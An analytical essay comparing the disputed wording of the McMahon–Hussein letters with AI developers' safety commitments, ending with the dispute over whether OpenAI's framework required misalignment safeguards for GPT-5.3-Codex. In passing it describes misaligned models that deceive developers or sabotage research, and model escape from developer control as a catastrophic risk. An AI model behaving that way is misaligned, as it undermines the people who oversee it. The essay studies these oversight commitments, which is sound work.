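# Ambiguous promises: the McMahon–Hussein letters and the safety commitments of AI companies

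## The letters of 1915–16 and the promises AI companies make

In the McMahon–Hussein correspondence, Hussein bin Ali, the Sharif of Mecca, and Sir Henry McMahon, the British High Commissioner in Egypt, exchanged ten letters between 14 July 1915 and 10 March 1916. McMahon promised that Britain would recognise and support Arab independence within certain limits. Hussein prepared a revolt against the Ottoman Empire, with which Britain was at war. British governments and Arab leaders later interpreted these limits in opposite ways, especially over Palestine, and historians still argue about them.

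Companies that build advanced AI models also make promises on which other people rely. They tell governments, outside testers and the public what they will do to keep their models safe. A commitment, in this sense, is a statement that a company will do something, or refrain from it, for the sake of safety, whether or not the statement is legally binding. The comparison with the McMahon–Hussein letters is only an analogy, but it is useful because officials and scholars have examined the wording of the letters for about a century, while the disputes over AI commitments are a few years old at most. The letters are a well-documented example of how a drafter (the party that chooses the words of a promise) and a recipient (the party that receives the promise or relies on it) can understand an agreement differently.

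### Ten letters in eight months

Hussein ruled Mecca under the Ottoman sultan. He was uneasy about the new governor of his province, the Hejaz, and about the railway to Medina, which made it easier for Istanbul to control him. His demands went well beyond the Hejaz. In May 1915 two Arab secret societies had given his son Faisal the Damascus Protocol, which described the territory they wanted in return for fighting on Britain's side, and Hussein asked for the same boundaries. British officials saw some military value in Arab fighters, but they cared more about the Ottoman call to holy war against the Allies, which might sway the roughly 70 million Muslims of British India. An alliance with Hussein, as Sharif of Mecca, would help counter that call.

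The English text in *The McMahon-Hussein correspondence, 1915-16*, taken from a British government paper of 1939, records the bargaining letter by letter. Hussein opened on 14 July 1915 by asking Britain to acknowledge Arab independence in an area that ran from Mersina and Adana, on the southern coast of today's Turkey, east to the Persian border, south to the Indian Ocean (leaving out Aden), and back up the Red Sea and the Mediterranean. He gave Britain thirty days to reply. McMahon answered on 30 August, writing warmly of Arab independence but calling it premature to discuss boundaries in the middle of a war. On 9 September Hussein complained of the letter's "ambiguity and its tone of coldness and hesitation", and wrote that everything now depended on whether Britain accepted his proposed boundaries. McMahon consulted London and on 24 October sent the letter that caused most of the later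 trouble.

On 5 November Hussein gave up his claim to Mersina and Adana but held on to Aleppo and Beirut, two vilayets (formal Ottoman provinces) that he described as purely Arab. He offered to leave the parts of Iraq that British troops occupied under British administration for a short time, in return for payment, and he asked for a "clear and definite answer". McMahon replied on 14 December, enclosing £20,000, but gave no clear answer on the two vilayets. He wrote that French interests were involved in both, so the question needed careful thought, and that he would write again about it.

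On 1 January 1916 Hussein agreed to set the matter aside during the war, but warned that he would ask for Beirut and its coast at the first opportunity afterwards and that France could not have "a span of land" in the region. McMahon replied on 25 January that he was pleased to see Hussein avoid harm to the Anglo-French alliance, but did not address the claim. The last two letters, of 18 February and 10 March, deal with preparations for the revolt, including gold, rifles, rice, flour and where to store them. The ten letters do not include the further message McMahon had promised on Aleppo and Beirut, and Hussein went to war with the boundary still unsettled.

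### The letter of 24 October 1915

McMahon first wrote that Mersina, Alexandretta and the Syrian areas "lying to the west of the districts of Damascus, Homs, Hama and Aleppo" were not purely Arab and should be excluded from the limits Hussein had asked for. He accepted the limits with that change, and without prejudice to Britain's existing treaties with Arab chiefs.

McMahon then added a general condition that his assurances applied to those regions in which Britain was "free to act without detriment to the interest of her ally, France", but he did not list them. In the first of five numbered points, he promised to recognize and support Arab independence everywhere within Hussein's limits, subject to the changes already made. He also promised to protect the Holy Places and to help the Arabs set up governments. In return he expected them to take European advice from Britain alone and to accept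 special administrative arrangements in the vilayets of Baghdad and Basra.

McMahon started with Hussein's description of the whole area and subtracted from it. Each subtraction is a reservation, an exception that limits what a promise covers, and some of the reservations in this letter are much clearer than others. One names the provinces of Baghdad and Basra. The reservation for the Syrian strip is ambiguous, which means its wording has two or more distinct meanings, because "districts" could mean the surroundings of four towns or something much larger. The French condition is closer to vague, since its general sense is plain but it has no sharp boundary. The letter never mentions Palestine, which lies south-west of Damascus. McMahon nevertheless closed by telling Hussein that the declaration would assure him "beyond all possible doubt" of British sympathy.

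Hussein's forces began the Arab Revolt in June 1916, a month after Britain and France had concluded the secret Sykes–Picot Agreement, which divided much of the same territory into areas of control and influence. In November 1917 the British government issued the Balfour Declaration, publicly promising to support a national home for the Jewish people in Palestine. Arab representatives held that Palestine lay inside Hussein's limits and that no reservation excluded it. British representatives held that it was excluded, either by the exclusion of western Syria or by the French condition. The two sides examined the letters together in 1939 but could not agree, as the Colonial Office's *Report of a Committee Set Up to Consider Certain Correspondence* (1939) records.

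### The forms an AI commitment takes

The most visible AI commitments are joint pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, made voluntary commitments at the White House that included having outsiders test their models before release. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. By the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to them at the time and four joined later. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.)

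The Seoul signatories promised to publish, before the next summit in France, a document explaining how they would handle severe risks. They were to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they would keep risks below them. If no mitigation would be enough, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. This promise is strong on its face, but each company was to set its own thresholds, with outside input, and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. The signatories could also change their approaches if they published the changes and the reasons. They also promised transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

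The current example is a single page, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 and President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has four layers: internal controls on the models, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Neither reporter identifies who drafted it. The companies made the pledge to the government and the public, but because it is voluntary, neither can sue a signatory for ignoring it. The parties already differ over how much the accord settles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were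 "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took Sacks to be treating the job as done.

A safety framework is a more detailed document, published by a company, that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR compared these frameworks in December 2025 and found that twelve companies had one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and has two main levels. A model reaches the "High" level if its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open up a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then promises safeguards during development as well. Each level is a trigger, a condition that makes a promised duty apply once a model meets it.

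These triggers have had practical consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to pause. Customers, governments and the public have reasons to rely on such a framework, but none of them had to agree to its wording, and the framework alone gives them no obvious way to enforce it.

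Access agreements differ in that the recipient is a particular organisation with people on site. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish the results. METR is acting as an external evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety work. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French site Clubic, that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

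The first results came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Such an agreement needs the consent of both parties, so METR has some say over the terms, and it could at least tell the public if the company broke them. Readers of the assessment also rely on the agreement but are not party to it.

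### California's law

The fourth form adds a government that can sue. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

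The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires such a company to write, publish and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

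When it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It may redact trade secrets and security matters from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

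Only the state's Attorney General can sue for breaches of these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in this group and a weak deterrent by itself. The larger change is that a company now breaks the law if it violates its own framework.

The legislature required each company to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations and outside assessment, but did not say how high a threshold may be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends this division of labour: the companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so they design the practices, and the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) objects that companies still write most of the disclosures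 themselves and that no law sets a substantive standard a model must meet before release. Both descriptions seem right. The law makes a clear promise enforceable, but if a company has written a vague one, the Attorney General has to start from that wording.

### Where the two halves differ

McMahon and Hussein bargained in secret during a war. They negotiated across English and Arabic through messengers, who also carried spoken messages. Each wanted something specific from the other, and Hussein risked his position and his life on the result. Most AI commitments, by contrast, are public from the first day, and the companies usually publish them in English. Anyone can compare this year's framework with last year's, whereas Hussein could not examine the dealings between London and Paris. The access agreement is the AI case that looks most like the letters, because two parties settled its terms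 between them and outsiders know only what those parties disclose.

The other large difference is that Hussein bargained over McMahon's promises, while the public does not bargain with a company over its safety framework. Hussein proposed the limits, complained when McMahon avoided them, and rejected part of the answer in writing. A company writes its framework alone and can revise it alone. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, and SB 53 lets companies make changes as long as they publish their reasons. McMahon could not have replaced his October letter with a new version, so Britain could only argue about what the original had meant.

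## How one phrase about Damascus came to have two readings

Most of that argument was over one phrase in the letter of 24 October, in which McMahon excluded Syrian land "lying to the west of the districts of Damascus, Homs, Hama and Aleppo". Whether Palestine is part of that land depends mainly on what "districts" means.

A promise can be unclear in at least three ways. Ambiguous wording has more than one distinct meaning, so two people may know everything about a piece of land and still disagree about whether the promise covers it. Vague wording has one meaning without a sharp boundary, so readers agree about the clear cases and argue about those near the edge, as they might with OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A promise can also be silent on a matter that later proves important, and readers then have to decide what the omission implies.

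McMahon's exclusion has all three problems. It is ambiguous because "districts" could mean either the Ottoman provinces around the four towns or just the towns' surroundings. Even if everyone had agreed on the smaller meaning, the exclusion would still have been vague, since nobody could have named the village where the surroundings of Damascus ended. McMahon was also silent about Palestine, and Hussein's proposed limits included it without naming it.

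### The map and the Arabic word

The four towns lie in a rough line about 300 kilometres long in inland Syria, with Damascus at the southern end, followed northwards by Homs, Hama and Aleppo. The Mediterranean coast lies to the west, beyond the mountains, and runs from Alexandretta in the north past Latakia, Tripoli and Beirut to Sidon. Palestine starts a little farther south, with the River Jordan and the Dead Sea along its eastern side. A line due west from Damascus reaches the sea near Sidon, and lines due west from the other three towns reach it farther north, so none of them crosses Palestine.

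Damascus was the capital of the Ottoman vilayet (province) of Syria, which included Homs and Hama and extended south, east of the Jordan, to the Gulf of Aqaba. The vilayet had four sanjaks (subdivisions): Damascus, Hama, Hauran and Karak. Most of the coast belonged to the vilayet of Beirut, which ended just north of Jaffa, while Mount Lebanon had its own government. Southern Palestine formed the sanjak of Jerusalem, which belonged to no vilayet and answered directly to Istanbul. The land west of the Jordan that Britain later governed as Palestine therefore consisted of the southern end of the vilayet of Beirut and the sanjak of Jerusalem. In the north, the vilayet of Aleppo had a stretch of coast at Alexandretta.

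McMahon's office wrote the letter in English, and a translator rendered "districts" as the Arabic *wilaya*. The Arab delegates who met British representatives in 1939 explained in a memorandum, printed by the Colonial Office, that the Arabic word can mean a province, a region or a district. Turkish borrowed it as *vilayet*, in the narrower sense of an administrative unit with fixed borders. The editor of The Middle East Journal adds in *Bone of Contention, Part II* (2015) that from the 1860s a vilayet was the highest-level division of the Ottoman Empire, and never a loose term like the English "district". The translation thus supports the province reading, which the English text alone barely does.

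The table shows which land McMahon excluded under each meaning, taking the four towns one at a time.

| Town | "District" means the town's surroundings | "District" means a sanjak | "District" means a vilayet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | Lebanon as far south as about Sidon | Mount Lebanon and the coast near Beirut | Lebanon and all the land west of the Jordan, if the vilayet of Syria is meant |
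| Homs | The coast north of Tripoli | No such sanjak; the town lay in the sanjak of Hama | No such vilayet |
| Hama | The coast south of Latakia | The coast from Tripoli to Latakia | No such vilayet |
| Aleppo | The coast between Latakia and Alexandretta | Nothing, because the sanjak reached the sea | Nothing, because the vilayet reached the sea |
| **Is Palestine excluded?** | No | No | Yes, through Damascus alone |

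Only the province reading excludes Palestine from the promise. The exclusion depends entirely on the word "Damascus", because the vilayet of Syria was the only one of these units that reached far enough south to have Palestine to its west.

### From al-Faruqi's list to Young's memorandum

The four names came from Muhammad Sharif al-Faruqi, an Arab lieutenant in the Ottoman army who crossed to the British lines at Gallipoli in August 1915. He belonged to one of the secret societies and claimed to know what Hussein wanted. Gilbert Clayton, the head of British military intelligence in Cairo, questioned him and wrote a memorandum on 11 October, two weeks before McMahon's letter. *The Invention of a Tradition* (Smith, 1993) quotes it at length. Al-Faruqi said that his movement wanted all the Arab countries but would take as much as it could get. Clayton expected the Arabs to accept some compromise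 over Syria, but thought they would almost certainly press for Damascus, Aleppo, Hama and Homs.

The list therefore began as a minimum, the places in Syria that the Arabs would insist on keeping. McMahon's office then used the same names to mark a boundary. They were poorly suited to this because a list of towns that someone refuses to give up does not show how far the land around them extends. The list is least informative about the land south of Damascus, where it names no towns.

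Historians have also disagreed about what al-Faruqi conceded. Isaiah Friedman, who argued that Britain had kept its word, wrote that al-Faruqi excluded Palestine by name. Smith checked that claim against Clayton's memorandum and found that al-Faruqi had instead asked for growing self-government in Palestine and Mesopotamia under British guidance. Smith also doubts, following the historian C. Ernest Dawn, that al-Faruqi had much effect on McMahon's offer. That may be true of the offer's substance, but the British representatives said in 1939 that McMahon had adapted the phrase from al-Faruqi's words.

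For about five years British officials took the phrase to mean the land beside the four towns. In April 1916 the Arab Bureau, a British intelligence office in Cairo, described the agreed area in a memorandum that McMahon forwarded to London. The area's western limit ran north along the Mediterranean to about latitude 33°, close to today's border between Israel and Lebanon, then turned inland and passed west of the four towns. Palestine was on the Arab side of that line. In 1918 the historian Arnold Toynbee, then working for the Foreign Office, also concluded that the October letter committed Britain to including Palestine in the Arab area.

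Major Hubert Young of the Foreign Office reinterpreted the phrase "district of Damascus" on 29 November 1920, days before Hussein's son Faisal arrived in London for talks. Young noticed that the Arabic text had *wilaya* and took the word in its Ottoman sense, so that the phrase meant the province whose capital was Damascus. He traced the province's western border through Lake Huleh and the Lake of Tiberias, down the Jordan, through the Dead Sea and along the Wadi Araba to the Gulf of Aqaba. On this reading, McMahon had promised the Arabs Transjordan, east of the Jordan, and excluded everything west of the river.

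Winston Churchill, as colonial secretary, adopted the argument in the government's White Paper of 1922. He wrote that the government had always read the exclusion this way, although the Arab Bureau and Toynbee had not. He cited only the "District of Damascus" and left out the other three towns, so he did not have to identify provinces for them.

Toynbee later observed that every British document contesting his reading was written after Britain was sure it would keep Palestine. The timing is suspicious, since the Allies had assigned Britain the mandate for Palestine in April 1920. But Young's reading can be convenient for Britain and still be correct, so it should be judged on the text.

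### Problems with the province reading

Anyone who accepts Young's reading has to explain why McMahon named four towns. Homs and Hama had no vilayets of their own and lay inside the vilayet of Syria, so if "Damascus" meant that whole province, naming them added nothing. The province's official name was also Syria, not Damascus. And the vilayet of Aleppo reached the Mediterranean, so there was no land to its west.

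Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, listed these weaknesses in an internal memorandum in January 1939. He added that McMahon had written of the "districts" of Mersina and Alexandretta in the same sentence, and these were not vilayets either. Halifax thought officials might explain away some of the problems one by one, but hardly all of them together. He also remarked that Arab critics did not yet seem to have noticed the more obvious defects, all of which they raised the following month.

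The British representatives answered all of these points except the one about Mersina and Alexandretta. They argued that Damascus and Aleppo were both capitals of vilayets, so the mention of Damascus should have been enough. They said McMahon added Homs and Hama because al-Faruqi had mentioned them, and to ensure the land between the two capitals stayed Arab. He could hardly have used the province's official name, they said, because he had just used "Syria" for the whole region from the Taurus Mountains to Sinai. This last answer is a good one, and a 1906 gazetteer also lists the province as the Vilayet of Damascus, so the objection based on the name is weaker than the Arab delegates made it sound.

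The answer about Aleppo is much less convincing. The British side granted that no land lay west of that vilayet, but held that McMahon was describing the coast only in a general way, and that the excluded land lay either to the west of the districts or in their western parts. McMahon had written only "to the west of". The British side also admitted that its reading cut the Arab state off from the Mediterranean altogether, although McMahon had not mentioned this. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Maugham, who spoke for the government, argued that McMahon did not need to mention it because it followed from the areas excluded. That still left Hussein, who had asked for a coastline from Sinai to Mersina, to work out a very large consequence for himself.

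Jonathan Schneer, a historian of the Balfour Declaration, explains the double meaning with an American example, an exclusion of land west of the districts of New York, New Haven, New London and Boston. Of these names, only New York is also the name of a state. The land west of New York begins in New Jersey if "district" means a city and its surroundings, but hundreds of kilometres away, on the far side of New York State, if it means a state.

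Schneer's example slightly favors Young's reading, because New York State shares the city's name. The Colonial Office report includes another comparison, by Sir Michael McDonnell, a former chief justice of Palestine who advised the Arab delegates. He argued that reading "the district of Damascus" as the vilayet of Syria is like reading "the district of Maidstone" as the county of Kent. Damascus was probably somewhere between the two, a capital whose name people sometimes used for its province. The difference mattered so much because the province extended very far south of its capital, which neither comparison shows.

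McDonnell also relied on the legal rule that if a word has a clear meaning in one part of a document, a reader should presume it has the same meaning where it is less clear. McMahon had named six "districts" in one sentence. Only one of the six towns, Aleppo, had officially given its name to a vilayet, but "surroundings" makes sense for all six.

The English text of the letter, as printed in *The McMahon-Hussein correspondence, 1915-16*, provides some further support. A few lines later McMahon wrote of the "vilayets" of Baghdad and Basra, so he knew the formal term and used it for formal provinces. This support is only limited, because in December he wrote of the "districts" of Mersina and Adana, even though Adana did have a vilayet. The Arabic text also used *wilaya* throughout, so Hussein could not have seen the contrast.

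Toynbee returned to the question in a 1970 exchange with Friedman and turned these objections into a dilemma. If *wilaya* did mean a province, then either McMahon did not know that the vilayet of Aleppo reached the sea and that Homs and Hama had no vilayets, or he knew this and used the word in two senses, to mean the province of Damascus but the surroundings of Homs, Hama and Aleppo. Toynbee could not believe either explanation. He found it incredible that McMahon would have made such serious commitments without checking the geography, and he thought that using the word in two senses would have been disingenuous and pointless.

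The dilemma disappears if McMahon was not thinking about Ottoman units at all. Eric Forbes Adam, a British official, had suggested this in 1921, and Toynbee himself ended up inclined to call the drafting "hopelessly muddle-headed". But this explanation does not help Young, because it would mean that McMahon was not thinking of the province of Damascus.

By 1939 the British representatives had in effect moved to another reading. They wrote that the best explanation was that McMahon used "districts" as al-Faruqi had, in a broad sense covering the whole Syrian hinterland down to the Gulf of Aqaba. This reading puts the boundary where Young put it, without relying on vilayets. It has a different weakness, which is that al-Faruqi's conversations in Cairo can explain why McMahon chose the phrase, but not how Hussein, who took no part in them, would have understood it. The British side conceded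 that al-Faruqi may not have been authorised to speak for Hussein, and that Hussein may not have known about the talks until later.

The British representatives said they relied more on the condition about French interests than on the four towns. Smith points out that Elie Kedourie, a historian who generally defended Britain's conduct, also considered the province reading untenable.

### Problems with the surroundings reading

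On the surroundings reading, each of the four names marks off a different stretch of coast. But the British side objected in 1939 that Hussein would hardly have wanted this reading. If the districts were small areas around the towns, the excluded land would begin almost at the outskirts of Damascus and include substantial parts of Transjordan and of the Hejaz Railway. The Arabs would then have lost more land in the east than if the districts were larger.

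Transjordan lies south of Damascus, so the exclusion could cover it only if the boundary continued south beyond the city. The Arab delegates ended the boundary at Damascus and placed the excluded strip roughly between Sidon and Alexandretta.

The point about the outskirts of Damascus is better. The Anti-Lebanon mountains and the Bekaa valley lie between the city and the coast, and a narrow reading of "district" excludes nearly all of that land from the Arab area. The Arab delegates counted the areas next to the towns as Arab, but McMahon did not say how wide those areas were. This vagueness could easily have led to a quarrel over the Bekaa. It makes little difference to Palestine, because the "surroundings" of Damascus would have to stretch more than 400 kilometres south for all of Palestine to lie west of them.

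"West" is slightly vague as well, since people often use it for land that is partly south. In 1923 the Duke of Devonshire, then colonial secretary, sent the Cabinet a memorandum that defended the government's position but conceded that the natural meaning of the phrase had to be "somewhat strained" to cover an area so far south. McDonnell listed clearer landmarks that McMahon could have chosen if he had wanted to describe Palestine: the sanjaks of Hauran and Ma'an, the Jordan and the Dead Sea, all directly to its east.

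McMahon's stated reason for the exclusion, that the areas were not purely Arab, also fits the northern coast better than Palestine. McDonnell pointed to the Alawites, Druze and Maronites who lived around Latakia and Tripoli and in Lebanon, and put the Arab share of Palestine's population at 95 per cent or more. In a memorandum a few days earlier, the British side had reported that only 300 of Bethlehem's 11,000 inhabitants in 1912 were Muslims, and that 10,000 of Nazareth's 15,000 people were Christians. But it also accepted that the great majority of Palestine's Christians were Arabs, so these figures do little to show that the country was not Arab.

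Two days after sending the letter, McMahon told London that the exclusion covered districts on the northern coasts of Syria, although he later said he had meant to exclude Palestine too. Tariq Tell concludes in *Husayn-McMahon Correspondence* (1914-1918-online, 2017) that, on any reasonable view of the geography, the excluded area could not have contained Palestine or Lebanon. His conclusion fits the map for Palestine but is harder to accept for Lebanon, because Lebanon is directly west of Damascus and even the Arab delegates placed most of its coast inside the excluded area.

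### What the omission of Palestine implies

If the phrase about the four districts does not cover Palestine, no other geographical description in the letter does. Each side then drew its own conclusion from McMahon's silence about Palestine.

The Arab delegates argued from the structure of the letter. They said that Hussein's limits included Palestine, which Britain did not dispute, and that McMahon had accepted those limits as a whole and made exceptions, rather than defining an area in his own words. The British representatives accepted this too, and agreed in the joint report that the promise included Palestine unless the letters excluded it.

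The next premise was that none of the exceptions covered Palestine. McMahon had not named Palestine, southern Syria or the sanjak of Jerusalem. Britain answered that a description can cover a place without naming it, and that both the phrase about the districts and the French condition covered Palestine this way. The final premise was that a party that wants an exception must state it. Britain replied that a fair reader considers the circumstances, which can make an unwritten exception plain.

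McMahon's letters support the Arab rule that exceptions had to be named. He named Mersina and Alexandretta when he excluded them, and he named Baghdad and Basra when he wanted special arrangements there. Hussein also named Aden when he excluded it, though it is far smaller than Palestine.

The delegates found more evidence in the later letters. In December McMahon discussed the vilayets of Aleppo and Beirut, and the Arab side argued that he would have added the sanjak of Jerusalem if he had wanted to reserve Palestine. The British answered that he was only replying to a point Hussein had raised, which is fair. The Arab side also argued that Hussein, who protested so strongly over Aleppo and Beirut, would have protested over Palestine if he had suspected he was losing it. Lord Maugham thought one could equally well conclude that Hussein had understood and accepted the exclusion. That seems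 less likely, because Hussein also asked for payment before he would leave British troops in parts of Iraq, and giving up Palestine without protest would have been out of character.

The British side made a cleverer argument from the letter of 1 January 1916, in which Hussein agreed to leave "Beirut and its coasts" to France for the time being. They argued that because the vilayet of Beirut extended almost to Jaffa, Hussein had provisionally given up nearly half of Palestine, whether he meant to or not. This depends on reading "Beirut" as a province rather than a town, the same ambiguity as in the dispute about Damascus. Hussein had also called the area "the northern parts and their coasts", but Lord Maugham replied that to someone writing from the Hejaz, the whole Mediterranean coast was in the north.

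Britain's argument began with the importance of Palestine. Three religions regarded it as holy, it had many foreign churches and schools, and its ports were close to the Suez Canal. The Arab delegates did not deny its special religious character. There is also good evidence that London had been treating it separately, since a government committee under Sir Maurice de Bunsen had concluded in June 1915 that its future must be "the subject of special negotiations". But that was an internal British report, and Hussein had no access to it.

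The British side inferred from Palestine's importance that no British official could have promised it to another state without express guarantees for its Christian and Jewish shrines. It asserted that the letter contained no such guarantees. It concluded that McMahon could not have supposed he was giving Palestine away, and that a well-informed reader such as Hussein should have realised this.

The Arab delegates disputed the claim about guarantees. McMahon had promised to protect "the Holy Places" against outside aggression, and they thought this promise even proved that he had Palestine in mind. The new Arab governments were also to have British advisers. The Treaty of Berlin of 1878 already protected access to the shrines and, they argued, would have bound any government that succeeded the Ottomans.

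Lord Maugham replied that "Holy Places" meant Mecca and Medina, which is plausible in a letter to the Sharif of Mecca. He added that even if McMahon had included Jerusalem, a promise to defend shrines from attack gave Britain and other Christian countries no rights in them, and that the Treaty of Berlin expressly reserved the rights of France. The argument had moved from something McMahon left out to what he meant by "Holy Places".

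The weakest step in the British argument is the one from Palestine's importance to its exclusion. Lord Maugham argued that Palestine's special position should have led a reader to understand the exceptions as covering it. He denied that he was treating it as excluded merely because McMahon had failed to mention it. But near the end of the October letter, McMahon told Hussein that he had confined himself to "the more vital and important questions", and that they could later discuss anything he had omitted. If Palestine was as important as Britain afterwards maintained, McMahon had all the more reason to name it in that letter.

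Britain could have used the same sentence to argue that Palestine was one of the matters left for later. Smith comes close to this argument when he writes that McMahon neither specifically promised nor specifically excluded Palestine. But he adds that Palestine lay within the limits Hussein had asked for, so Hussein could logically expect it to stay there. Smith, like Balfour, thinks Britain did promise Palestine to Hussein, if only inadvertently, by failing to exclude it.

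## AI safety commitments whose trigger was read in two ways

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that this rating required. OpenAI replied that the rating alone did not require them. As in the argument over "districts", the two sides disagreed about what the same words meant.

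### The wording of the framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists in a table each level of dangerous capability, the severe harm it could lead to, and the safeguards that OpenAI will require. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

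The column on harm lists two risks. Attackers could use the model to launch far more attacks than before. A model able to get around OpenAI's technical restraints might also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", leave the company unable to track or reduce any other risk. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

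In the column on safeguards, OpenAI required tighter security, protection against misuse "for external deployment", and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff. The autonomy condition appears in the column on harm but not in the one on safeguards.

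### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project took the safeguards column as complete. On its reading, a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The accusation had legal weight because SB 53 had made such frameworks binding in January.

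OpenAI had already given its answer in the safety report released with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that readers might think every High cybersecurity rating called for these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading the framework required nothing further.

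Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also found the passage unambiguous and concluded in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI had violated its framework.

They overstate the case a little, because OpenAI has a respectable argument from the table. The safeguards in each row are meant to reduce the harms in that row, and the only harm here that misalignment safeguards would reduce depends on long-range autonomy, so they would do little for a model that lacks it. A second table in the framework also connects the two capabilities. It includes a proposal that OpenAI require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy is High or Critical in any category. This is weaker support than it first seems, because the proposal also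 covers biology and AI self-improvement, where a High rating alone doesn't require misalignment safeguards. The proposal would therefore have had a purpose even if a High cybersecurity rating were enough by itself to require them.

The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better. OpenAI wrote conditions into that column, such as "for external deployment", but autonomy was not one of them. The Arab delegates argued similarly in 1939, pointing out that McMahon had named the places he wanted to exclude.

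An appendix to the framework provides better evidence for the Midas Project's reading. It lists claims OpenAI could make to show that a model meets the misalignment standard, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. That item makes sense if a High rating is enough to trigger the duty. But on OpenAI's reading the duty applies only to models with long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could never make this claim about a model the duty covers. The item would be as redundant as the names Homs and Hama are on Young's reading of the October letter. OpenAI described the appendix as illustrative, so the item is weaker evidence than it would be in the table, but it still favors the Midas Project's reading.

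It is still fair to call the table ambiguous. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, online commentary already described it as unclear whether the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. No OpenAI model had a High cybersecurity rating then, so nobody invented the doubt to excuse GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also had ten months after that commentary to correct the wording. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release.

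In OpenAI's row, the doubt is about whether a condition in one column limits a duty in the next. Nobody disputes the meaning of any word in the row, whereas the ambiguity in McMahon's letter comes from a single word, "districts", which has two meanings. OpenAI also admitted that its text could be read the other way, while Churchill made no such admission in 1922.

### What each reading requires when nobody can measure autonomy

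The Midas Project reads the promise as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model that has a High cybersecurity rating and is used internally at large scale. OpenAI reads it as requiring those safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is stricter, since a company that always follows it will also follow OpenAI's, but not the reverse. The two readings give different results only for a model that meets the first two conditions but lacks long-range autonomy.

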